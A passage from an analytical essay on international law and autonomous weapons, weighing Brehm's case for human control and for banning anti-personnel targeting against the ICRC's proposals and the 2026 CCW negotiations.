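People must also be able to explain why the weapon selected someone. When state agents kill a person, human rights law requires an investigation that can determine whether the force was justified, and this duty continues in armed conflict. Brehm infers that a state violates the right to life if it uses a technology that makes such a finding impossible from the outset. She quotes three opponents of a ban who concede that people may not always understand how autonomous systems reach decisions. By analogy with European cases on secret surveillance, she also suggests that people within range of an autonomous weapon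 should be able to challenge its deployment before it fires at anyone, though no judgement she cites applies this reasoning to weapons.

Brehm states the standard for hostilities with varying confidence. She writes in her study's summary that people "must" exercise constant control, but in her concluding remarks that the law "arguably" calls for it. The second wording fits her evidence better. Article 36 was similarly careful in 2014, when it told delegates that the principles of humanity "can be seen to require" human moral reasoning about individual attacks, and that a new legal instrument seemed necessary to make this explicit.

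The word "frequent" also doesn't specify an interval. A check every ten minutes might be enough over an empty desert but useless beside a busy road. A flexible standard can fit both places, but it does little to help an officer decide whether a planned mission is legal.

The standard would also make AWS less useful to armed forces, which, as Brehm notes, want autonomy partly to keep fighting where the enemy blocks communications. Nobody can adjust a weapon that is out of contact, so her rule would confine it to very short missions or forbid it. A defence ministry that wants AWS for this purpose has a strong reason to reject her reading.

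### Is human judgement at the planning stage enough?

Her opponents answer that people can do the necessary thinking before the mission. In Brehm's account, the military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher imagine a weapon that starts with a maximum level of acceptable civilian damage and adjusts it as conditions change. They also contemplate algorithms that could measure doubt precisely, so that the weapon would hold fire when doubt passed a set threshold. The scholar Marco Sassòli argues that a machine following its algorithms is following a plan that people made.

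Israel made much the same argument at the Geneva meeting in April 2015. According to Wareham, its delegates said that autonomous weapons would operate as people had designed and programmed them, without making decisions or exercising judgement themselves. People would exercise judgement when developing, testing and approving the weapon, and again when deciding to use it.

The other part of the case is that it seems perverse to forbid an AWS for lacking human supervision if it would wrongly kill fewer people overall than soldiers do. Brehm concedes that IHL lends itself to this reasoning. IHL tolerates some wrongful deaths, both as incidental casualties and as mistakes made despite precautions, and it has few rules on how an attacker must reach a decision.

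To counter this, she draws on Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who argue for a duty of continuing discretion. IHL requires attackers to do what is "feasible" and "reasonable", but nobody can determine in advance what that will mean in a particular situation, so attackers must remain able to adjust. Lieblich and Benvenisti therefore consider it unlawful to leave the final targeting decision to a programme that nobody can alter in real time.

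Peter Margulies, another legal scholar, asks for less control. His "dynamic diligence" requires limits on how long and how far the weapon operates independently, frequent, periodic assessments and, where necessary, changes to its inputs, its outputs and how it interacts with its operators. It does not require a person to authorise each target in advance.

Brehm's standard of "continuous or at least frequent, periodic" human control accommodates both Lieblich and Benvenisti, who argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful, and Margulies, who wants accountability for their use. A weapon that operates alone between checks could satisfy Margulies but not Lieblich and Benvenisti. Because Brehm accepts either kind of control, she leaves open how much autonomy the law would permit.

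Her side has a good argument from the treaty's text. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one, which can't become apparent to people who aren't watching. An ICRC commentary from 1987 adds that attackers too far away to observe the target directly must be even more cautious. The American manual also accepts that precautions may include monitoring the weapon, and that these may matter more when its autonomous functions are more sophisticated.

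But the treaty requires only feasible precautions. Once a weapon has flown beyond radio contact, its user can't feasibly check on it, and Schmitt and Thurnher's side could say that the user met the duty at the planning stage. William Boothby, a British weapons lawyer, thinks planning may be enough in some areas, depending on the pattern of civilian life, but he finds it unsatisfactory to argue that precautions become infeasible simply because no person is there to take them. The dispute is about whether an attacker fails to take precautions by choosing a weapon that nobody can recall. For a cruise missile, the usual answer is no, and Brehm agrees so long as people have sufficiently limited the time and space in which it operates independently. For a week-long mission against human shapes, her side has a much stronger argument. The treaty doesn't settle the cases in between.

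Her reply about results is weaker in one respect. To make autonomous targeting work, engineers have to set a tolerance for error, and so accept in advance that the weapon will sometimes select the wrong people. Brehm distinguishes this from an officer's having to allow for the inaccuracy of artillery. But the officer also knows that some shells will miss, so the difference seems smaller than she suggests. Her argument from the structure of the rules is stronger. The rules apply to each attack, so a good average over a hundred attacks doesn't excuse one that somebody could and should have stopped.

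### Later attempts to define control

The joint report that SIPRI (2020) published with the ICRC proposes three kinds of control measure. Users can restrict the weapon itself, including its targets, range and operating time. They can control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out, and they can supervise the weapon and intervene. Brehm's standard relies on the first and third. Separating the measures makes it easier to see how one might partly compensate for another, as when a commander accepts less supervision over an empty stretch of sea, but someone must still decide how much control is enough.

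Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) pay more attention to the quality of control. In their working paper, they consider operator training, system design and the powers that only human operators should hold. This fills a gap in a standard based mainly on frequency, since an operator may look at a screen every thirty seconds and approve whatever it shows because he doesn't understand the system or has learned to trust it. Brehm's duty to explain addresses part of the problem, but a person can give an explanation afterwards and still have supervised the system poorly at the time.

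The two authors return to the subject in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, which gives human control three purposes: to prevent malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. The third goes further than Brehm's basic legal reading, under which control is whatever a person needs to comply with the law.

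Other writers define human control more loosely. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats it as all the structures people create to manage war, including doctrine and procedures, and warns against looking only at individual engagements. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that even a system with no human supervisor can be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will and does not replace it. This works reasonably well for the hour against tanks, where the commander knows what he wants destroyed, but badly for the week against human shapes, because a general wish to kill only lawful targets does not tell the weapon which people those will be. Under both accounts, an operation can count as controlled even though nobody can notice that an attack has become unlawful, while Brehm thinks the law requires that someone can.

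In 2015 Greece asked what the legal basis for a prohibition would be if autonomous weapons could fully comply with IHL. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue against AWS even if the weapons follow the rules on hostilities better than people do, and they open with a line from Dostoevsky about man's wish for "independent choice". Brehm had touched on a related concern in a footnote citing the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who warns that machines that cannot disobey remove an important restraint on violence, the conscience of the people who carry it out. This kind of objection holds however much the technology improves. But it is a reason to change the law or to refrain from what the law allows, and it can't show that the existing rules on attack already demand constant control.

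A 2026 objection in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is that the phrase "meaningful human control" itself holds back regulation. The record of the 2015 meeting gives this some support, although many states there welcomed the idea. According to Wareham, Switzerland regarded the concept as an ethical issue, not a legal one, and said that adjectives such as "meaningful" and "effective" had no meaning by themselves. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said it was confused by the idea. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought that requiring meaningful human control was the same as banning fully autonomous weapons.

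Governments could therefore endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" without agreeing to any particular limit. The phrase may not have caused the delay, since several military powers also opposed new law for their own reasons. Brehm's standard is less open to the objection because negotiators could write a maximum duration, a maximum area and a duty to monitor each attack into a treaty without using the word "meaningful". They would still have to agree on the numbers, which she left out.

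## Should autonomous weapons be allowed to target people?

Limits on time and area restrict where an AWS may strike, but not what it may strike. In 2017 Brehm accepted that such weapons have some lawful uses in hostilities and asked for close control over them. In a 2019 note for Article 36, she called for a complete ban on using them to target people. Her argument for the ban is mostly moral, and she offers it as a reason to make new law.

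### How a sensor picks out a target

Richard Moyes had set out the technical idea behind the note three months earlier, in a discussion paper for Article 36. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", firing at a place because somebody believes the target is there. An AWS applies force to a "what". It stores a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that represents a target, and fires wherever and whenever its sensors detect a match.

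Many older weapons work like this. Landmines respond to weight, some torpedoes to sound, and some anti-tank munitions to the shape of a heat source. Moyes's simplest example is an anti-personnel mine that explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms. The designer had soldiers in mind, but a child or a goat also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine set to 150 kilograms responds to far fewer things. Designers can narrow a profile further, but the weapon will then miss some intended targets.

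A profile for people would have to rely on what Brehm calls "proxy indicators", such as contours, features or gestures. None of these by itself makes a person a lawful target.

### Hitting the wrong people

Some supporters of autonomous weapons cite drone "signature strikes" as evidence that sensor data can identify lawful targets even when the attackers don't know who the people are. Brehm points out that people intervened before and during each of these strikes, and that lawyers still objected to them.

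Brehm returns to the mismatch between such patterns and the legal definitions. She adds that detecting a firearm would never be enough to classify someone as a target, even in combination with the person's clothes, gestures, height and location. Another objection was that the attackers had too little evidence that the people they killed fitted the category. Brehm asks what evidence a machine would need to overturn the presumption that someone is a civilian when equipment fails and the enemy is trying to deceive the machine. Acheson, Moyes and Nash had also argued in 2014 that the categories put men of a certain age and religion, in certain regions, at disproportionate risk.

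The example of signature strikes supports her argument less than it seems to, because people approved those strikes and a ban on AWS would not have stopped them. It does show that a bad category produces bad targets whether a person or a machine applies it, and that an AWS would apply it without anyone looking at the particular case.

This is also the part of her argument that progress in AI could weaken most. AI systems in 2026 recognise objects and describe whole scenes far better than they did when she wrote, so the objection that a weapon might mistake a shovel for a rifle is much weaker than it was. But an image doesn't show some of the facts that matter. For example, whether a man has a continuous combat function depends on what he has been doing for weeks. Lawyers also disagree about what counts as direct participation in hostilities, so many of the hardest cases have no agreed correct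 answer against which to measure a machine's accuracy.

### Who has to prove what

If a weapon can't reliably tell fighters from civilians, its users can remove everyone from the area and control who enters. Brehm calls such measures "work-arounds" and fears that anyone found inside the zone will then have to show that he is not a target, although the law requires the attacker to show that he is. The Samsung engineer's claim that anyone who crosses the line automatically becomes an enemy reverses the burden in this way.

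Her best example concerns medical staff. An army could give them tags that a sensor can read, which would probably save lives. But a medic who had lost her tag, or never received one, might then seem to have forfeited her protection. Under existing law, the red cross emblem makes protection visible but does not create it, so a medic without the emblem remains protected, even if she carries a light weapon.

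This is a prediction about how armies will come to think, and Brehm doesn't show that it is inevitable. A treaty could require the tags and state that their absence proves nothing. But that rule wouldn't protect untagged people from a weapon that fires on them by default.

Brehm is equally wary of "imaginary techno-fixes", meaning unspecified future inventions that are supposed to solve the problem. She cites Arkin's "ethical governor", a proposed software component to keep a robot's use of force within the law. Refusing to base policy on a device that doesn't exist is reasonable. But a permanent ban can't be based on the failings of 2019's machines either, and Brehm's "more fundamental" objections rest on other grounds.

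### Wrong even when the target is lawful

Brehm objects to how an autonomous weapon selects the people it kills, even if it makes no mistakes and kills only enemy fighters. She groups her reasons under four words: unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

By "unreasoned" Brehm means that nobody decides to kill the particular person who is targeted. She quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that a killing must be intentional to be meaningful, and that to intend it, one must understand what it signifies. IHL permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them. A sniper who sees a terrified conscript running away may let him go, whereas an AWS fires at whatever matches its profile. Better sensors would not change this. Even if an engineer added "running away" to the list of exceptions, somebody would still have decided whether to fire before the conscript appeared.

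"Unaccountable" refers to the difficulty of explaining afterwards why the weapon selected someone. Brehm considers it unfair to hold an officer formally responsible for a system he could not properly understand or control. Her 2017 study draws a comparison with *Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation partly because Russia had not explained the method or algorithm it used to distribute convicts among prisons. It seems reasonable to expect at least as much explanation from a state that has killed someone.

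Technology could partly answer this objection. AI systems in 2026 readily explain their outputs in ordinary language, but a plausible explanation doesn't always accurately describe the computation that produced the output, and researchers can only partly trace that computation. The target profiles that are easiest to explain tend to be the crudest. An investigator can establish, for example, that a gun fired because a warm, upright shape crossed a line, but this doesn't tell her whether the man was a lawful target.

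The third charge, "unjust", concerns discrimination. IHL prohibits adverse distinctions based on race, sex, religion and similar grounds. If a profile treats being a young man as evidence of being a fighter, civilian men receive less protection than civilian women. Brehm finds this harder to justify than a profile based on military insignia, because people can't easily change their sex. The problem is partly technical, since engineers can test for such bias and reduce it. But they need to know which differences the law permits, and armies and manufacturers often keep their algorithms secret from people who might check them for bias.

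The broadest objection is that it is inhumane for autonomous weapons to target people. Brehm quotes Heyns, who told delegates in 2016 that people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". In her view, such targeting fails to treat the victim as a fellow human being of equal worth.

### Surveillance, profiling and dignity

In the closing pages of the 2017 study, Brehm argues that human rights law governs how a state chooses its targets as well as what happens to them. A weapon that searches for people has to monitor everyone within range, and one connected to wider databases could also use data on their movements, habits and relationships.

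Brehm cites a 2006 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police had searched large datasets for terrorist "sleepers", using criteria such as age, faith, country of birth and enrolment in education. The search affected between 200,000 and 300,000 people. The court held that a general terrorist threat could not justify it, and that the police needed facts pointing to a concrete danger. In *Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights also found that the police could not act against a human rights activist merely because his name was in a database of potential extremists. Brehm is concerned that profiling means judging a person by the past behaviour of strangers who resemble him.

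Brehm compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court objected that such sentences treat people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". Courts in India and South Africa also stressed the need to look at the individual. Brehm sees the same "calculated blindness" in an AWS, which applies a rule fixed in advance and cannot take into account anything the rule leaves out.

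The comparison is strong for policing, where the law already requires a judgement about each person. It is much weaker on the battlefield, because a condemned prisoner is in custody and there is time to hear him, while IHL allows a soldier to be killed simply for belonging to the enemy's forces. Sassòli had objected that killing in war is not a way of rendering justice. Brehm replies that the procedure can still be dehumanising, but this doesn't explain why an AWS is worse than a shell fired at a trench at night, whose victims are just as anonymous to the gunners. Her best available explanation is Moyes's point that the gunners have at least decided to attack the people in that trench at that moment. That difference matters, but it may not be enough on its own to justify a ban.

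### What if the machine kills fewer civilians?

Soldiers panic, get tired and take revenge. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers do in the same fighting, a ban would protect the dignity of the people the weapon would have targeted, but more bystanders would die. Those bystanders have dignity too, and few of them would accept a higher risk of death so that a human could make the decision to shoot.

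Brehm has two answers. The first is that the comparison is "techno-solutionism", because it assumes a machine that doesn't exist and, as she argued in 2017, treats calculation as legal judgement. The second is that at least some of her objections are "overriding", so good results would not outweigh them. The first answer gets weaker as machines improve. The second is consistent, but she never says how many additional deaths she would accept, and a reader who thinks results matter most has little reason to agree with her.

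A more practical answer is that software that can recognise a civilian can also help a soldier, by warning a gunner or blocking his shot. An army could therefore gain much of the protection for civilians while leaving the decision to attack with a person. This fails where the operator has lost contact with the weapon or has only seconds to act, and in those situations the dispute over whether saving lives outweighs dignity remains.

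### Why "lethal" is a poor dividing line

Brehm can point to several precedents for a rule that specifically protects people. States have banned exploding bullets and blinding laser weapons, and they treat anti-personnel mines more strictly than other mines. But she thinks a ban on targeting people would not be enough, because many of her objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects. A tank usually has a crew, and a building may have people inside. She allows that attacks on objects may be justifiable in limited circumstances, which she leaves for others to define. This exception is a weak point in her position. If an attack is wrong because it reduces a person to data, it is unclear why a tank's crew should matter less than a soldier walking beside it.

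A German army position paper of October 2019 shows how a narrow ban might work in practice. It raised particular concerns about weapons intended mainly for use against people, which supports Brehm. However, it defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one meant primarily to apply deadly force solely against persons, and that perceives, assesses, decides, acts and learns without any human influence. A sentry gun that shoots intruders but does not learn would fall outside that definition. So would a weapon designed for use against both people and vehicles, or one meant only to injure.

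The CCW talks also use the word "lethal", which Brehm criticised in 2017. Manufacturers were selling robots armed with weapons branded as "non-lethal" to intercept people. A US Air Force account from 2004 describes a patrol robot called Scout using pepper spray on an intruder who had ignored its controller's commands. The maker of RiotBot advertised it for prisons, riot control and "urban warfare", with a weapon that could fire more than 700 rounds of pepper powder a minute. The harm such a weapon does depends on how people use it and who is hit, and an irritant that most people survive can kill someone.

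Stopping a person may also be a brief restriction on movement in legal terms or, if it lasts longer or involves more coercion, a deprivation of liberty. In *Gahramanov v. Azerbaijan* (2013), airport officials held a passenger because of a database error, and the European Court found no deprivation of liberty. Brehm notes that a human official had intervened and corrected the mistake in time. She concludes that in policing, a robot with pepper spray needs essentially the same individual human control as one with a machine gun.

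### The ICRC's position

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules prohibiting AWS whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and AWS designed or used to apply force against persons. It recommended that states restrict all other AWS by limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off.

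The ICRC has kept to this structure since. In June 2026 it explained that it does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, only to prevent the use of the most unacceptable ones. Its experts were still defending both prohibitions in August, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). One of them objected that anti-personnel systems reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Brehm had quoted a similar remark by Heyns.

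Brehm and the ICRC reach the same conclusion about targeting people, and both rely on human dignity and the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons also partly addresses her complaint about accountability, since it would exclude systems whose effects nobody can explain. Its restrictions on the remaining weapons resemble the bounded attack on tanks she was prepared to accept in 2017, and are clearer for negotiators than her own requirement of "continuous or at least frequent" control.

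Brehm and the ICRC differ more on the means. The ICRC proposes keeping civilians away from an AWS as one safeguard, while Brehm sees zones emptied of civilians as a threat to the presumption that people are protected. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because under the ICRC's rules the weapons in those zones could attack only objects. Brehm also discusses policing, surveillance and discrimination far more than the ICRC, whose proposals centre on armed conflict. A treaty that closely followed those proposals could therefore fail to regulate police robots.

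The similarities are not evidence that Brehm shaped the ICRC's policy, and nothing on the public record shows that she drafted it. The ICRC told the GGE in April 2018, nineteen months before her note, that ethical concerns might rule out anti-personnel AWS, and she cited that statement to support her own proposal. Her proposal also came after Moyes's proposal to prohibit systems that target people.

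### Where the treaty talks stand

Reports of real weapons made the question more urgent. In 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quoted a UN report on Libya that described weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. But in August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly.

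Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons grew in 2023. The ICRC noted that year that 32 Latin American and Caribbean states had called for urgent negotiations in February. In October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ICRC counted 164 states in favour of a UN General Assembly resolution, tabled by Austria, on the need to address the weapons, though the resolution did not commit them to a ban.

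By the summer of 2026 the deadline was out of reach, and attention turned to the CCW's Review Conference in November. The ICRC (2026) urged states to use it to start negotiations on a new protocol. According to The Irish Times (2026), Guterres and Spoljaric warned on 25 August that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", referring to machines autonomously targeting humans. Three days later the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain.

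The GGE finished its work in September with a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. Løvold works with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and gives the most detailed account of the conference that followed. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations, and many more shared the aim, according to Stop Killer Robots' own tally, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But under the CCW's consensus rule Russia could block the agenda on the first day, and on the last night the treaty's supporters gave up one term after another. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate"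 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

On 21 November the conference agreed to develop a possible accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that any resulting rules could be binding or optional. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

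The lost words matter more than the new date for a ban on targeting people. States may still propose a ban during the next two years, but the mandate doesn't require them to discuss it, and Russia or the United States can veto it at the end. Løvold concludes that governments serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, where a majority could write a treaty without the consent of the states most likely to build the weapons.
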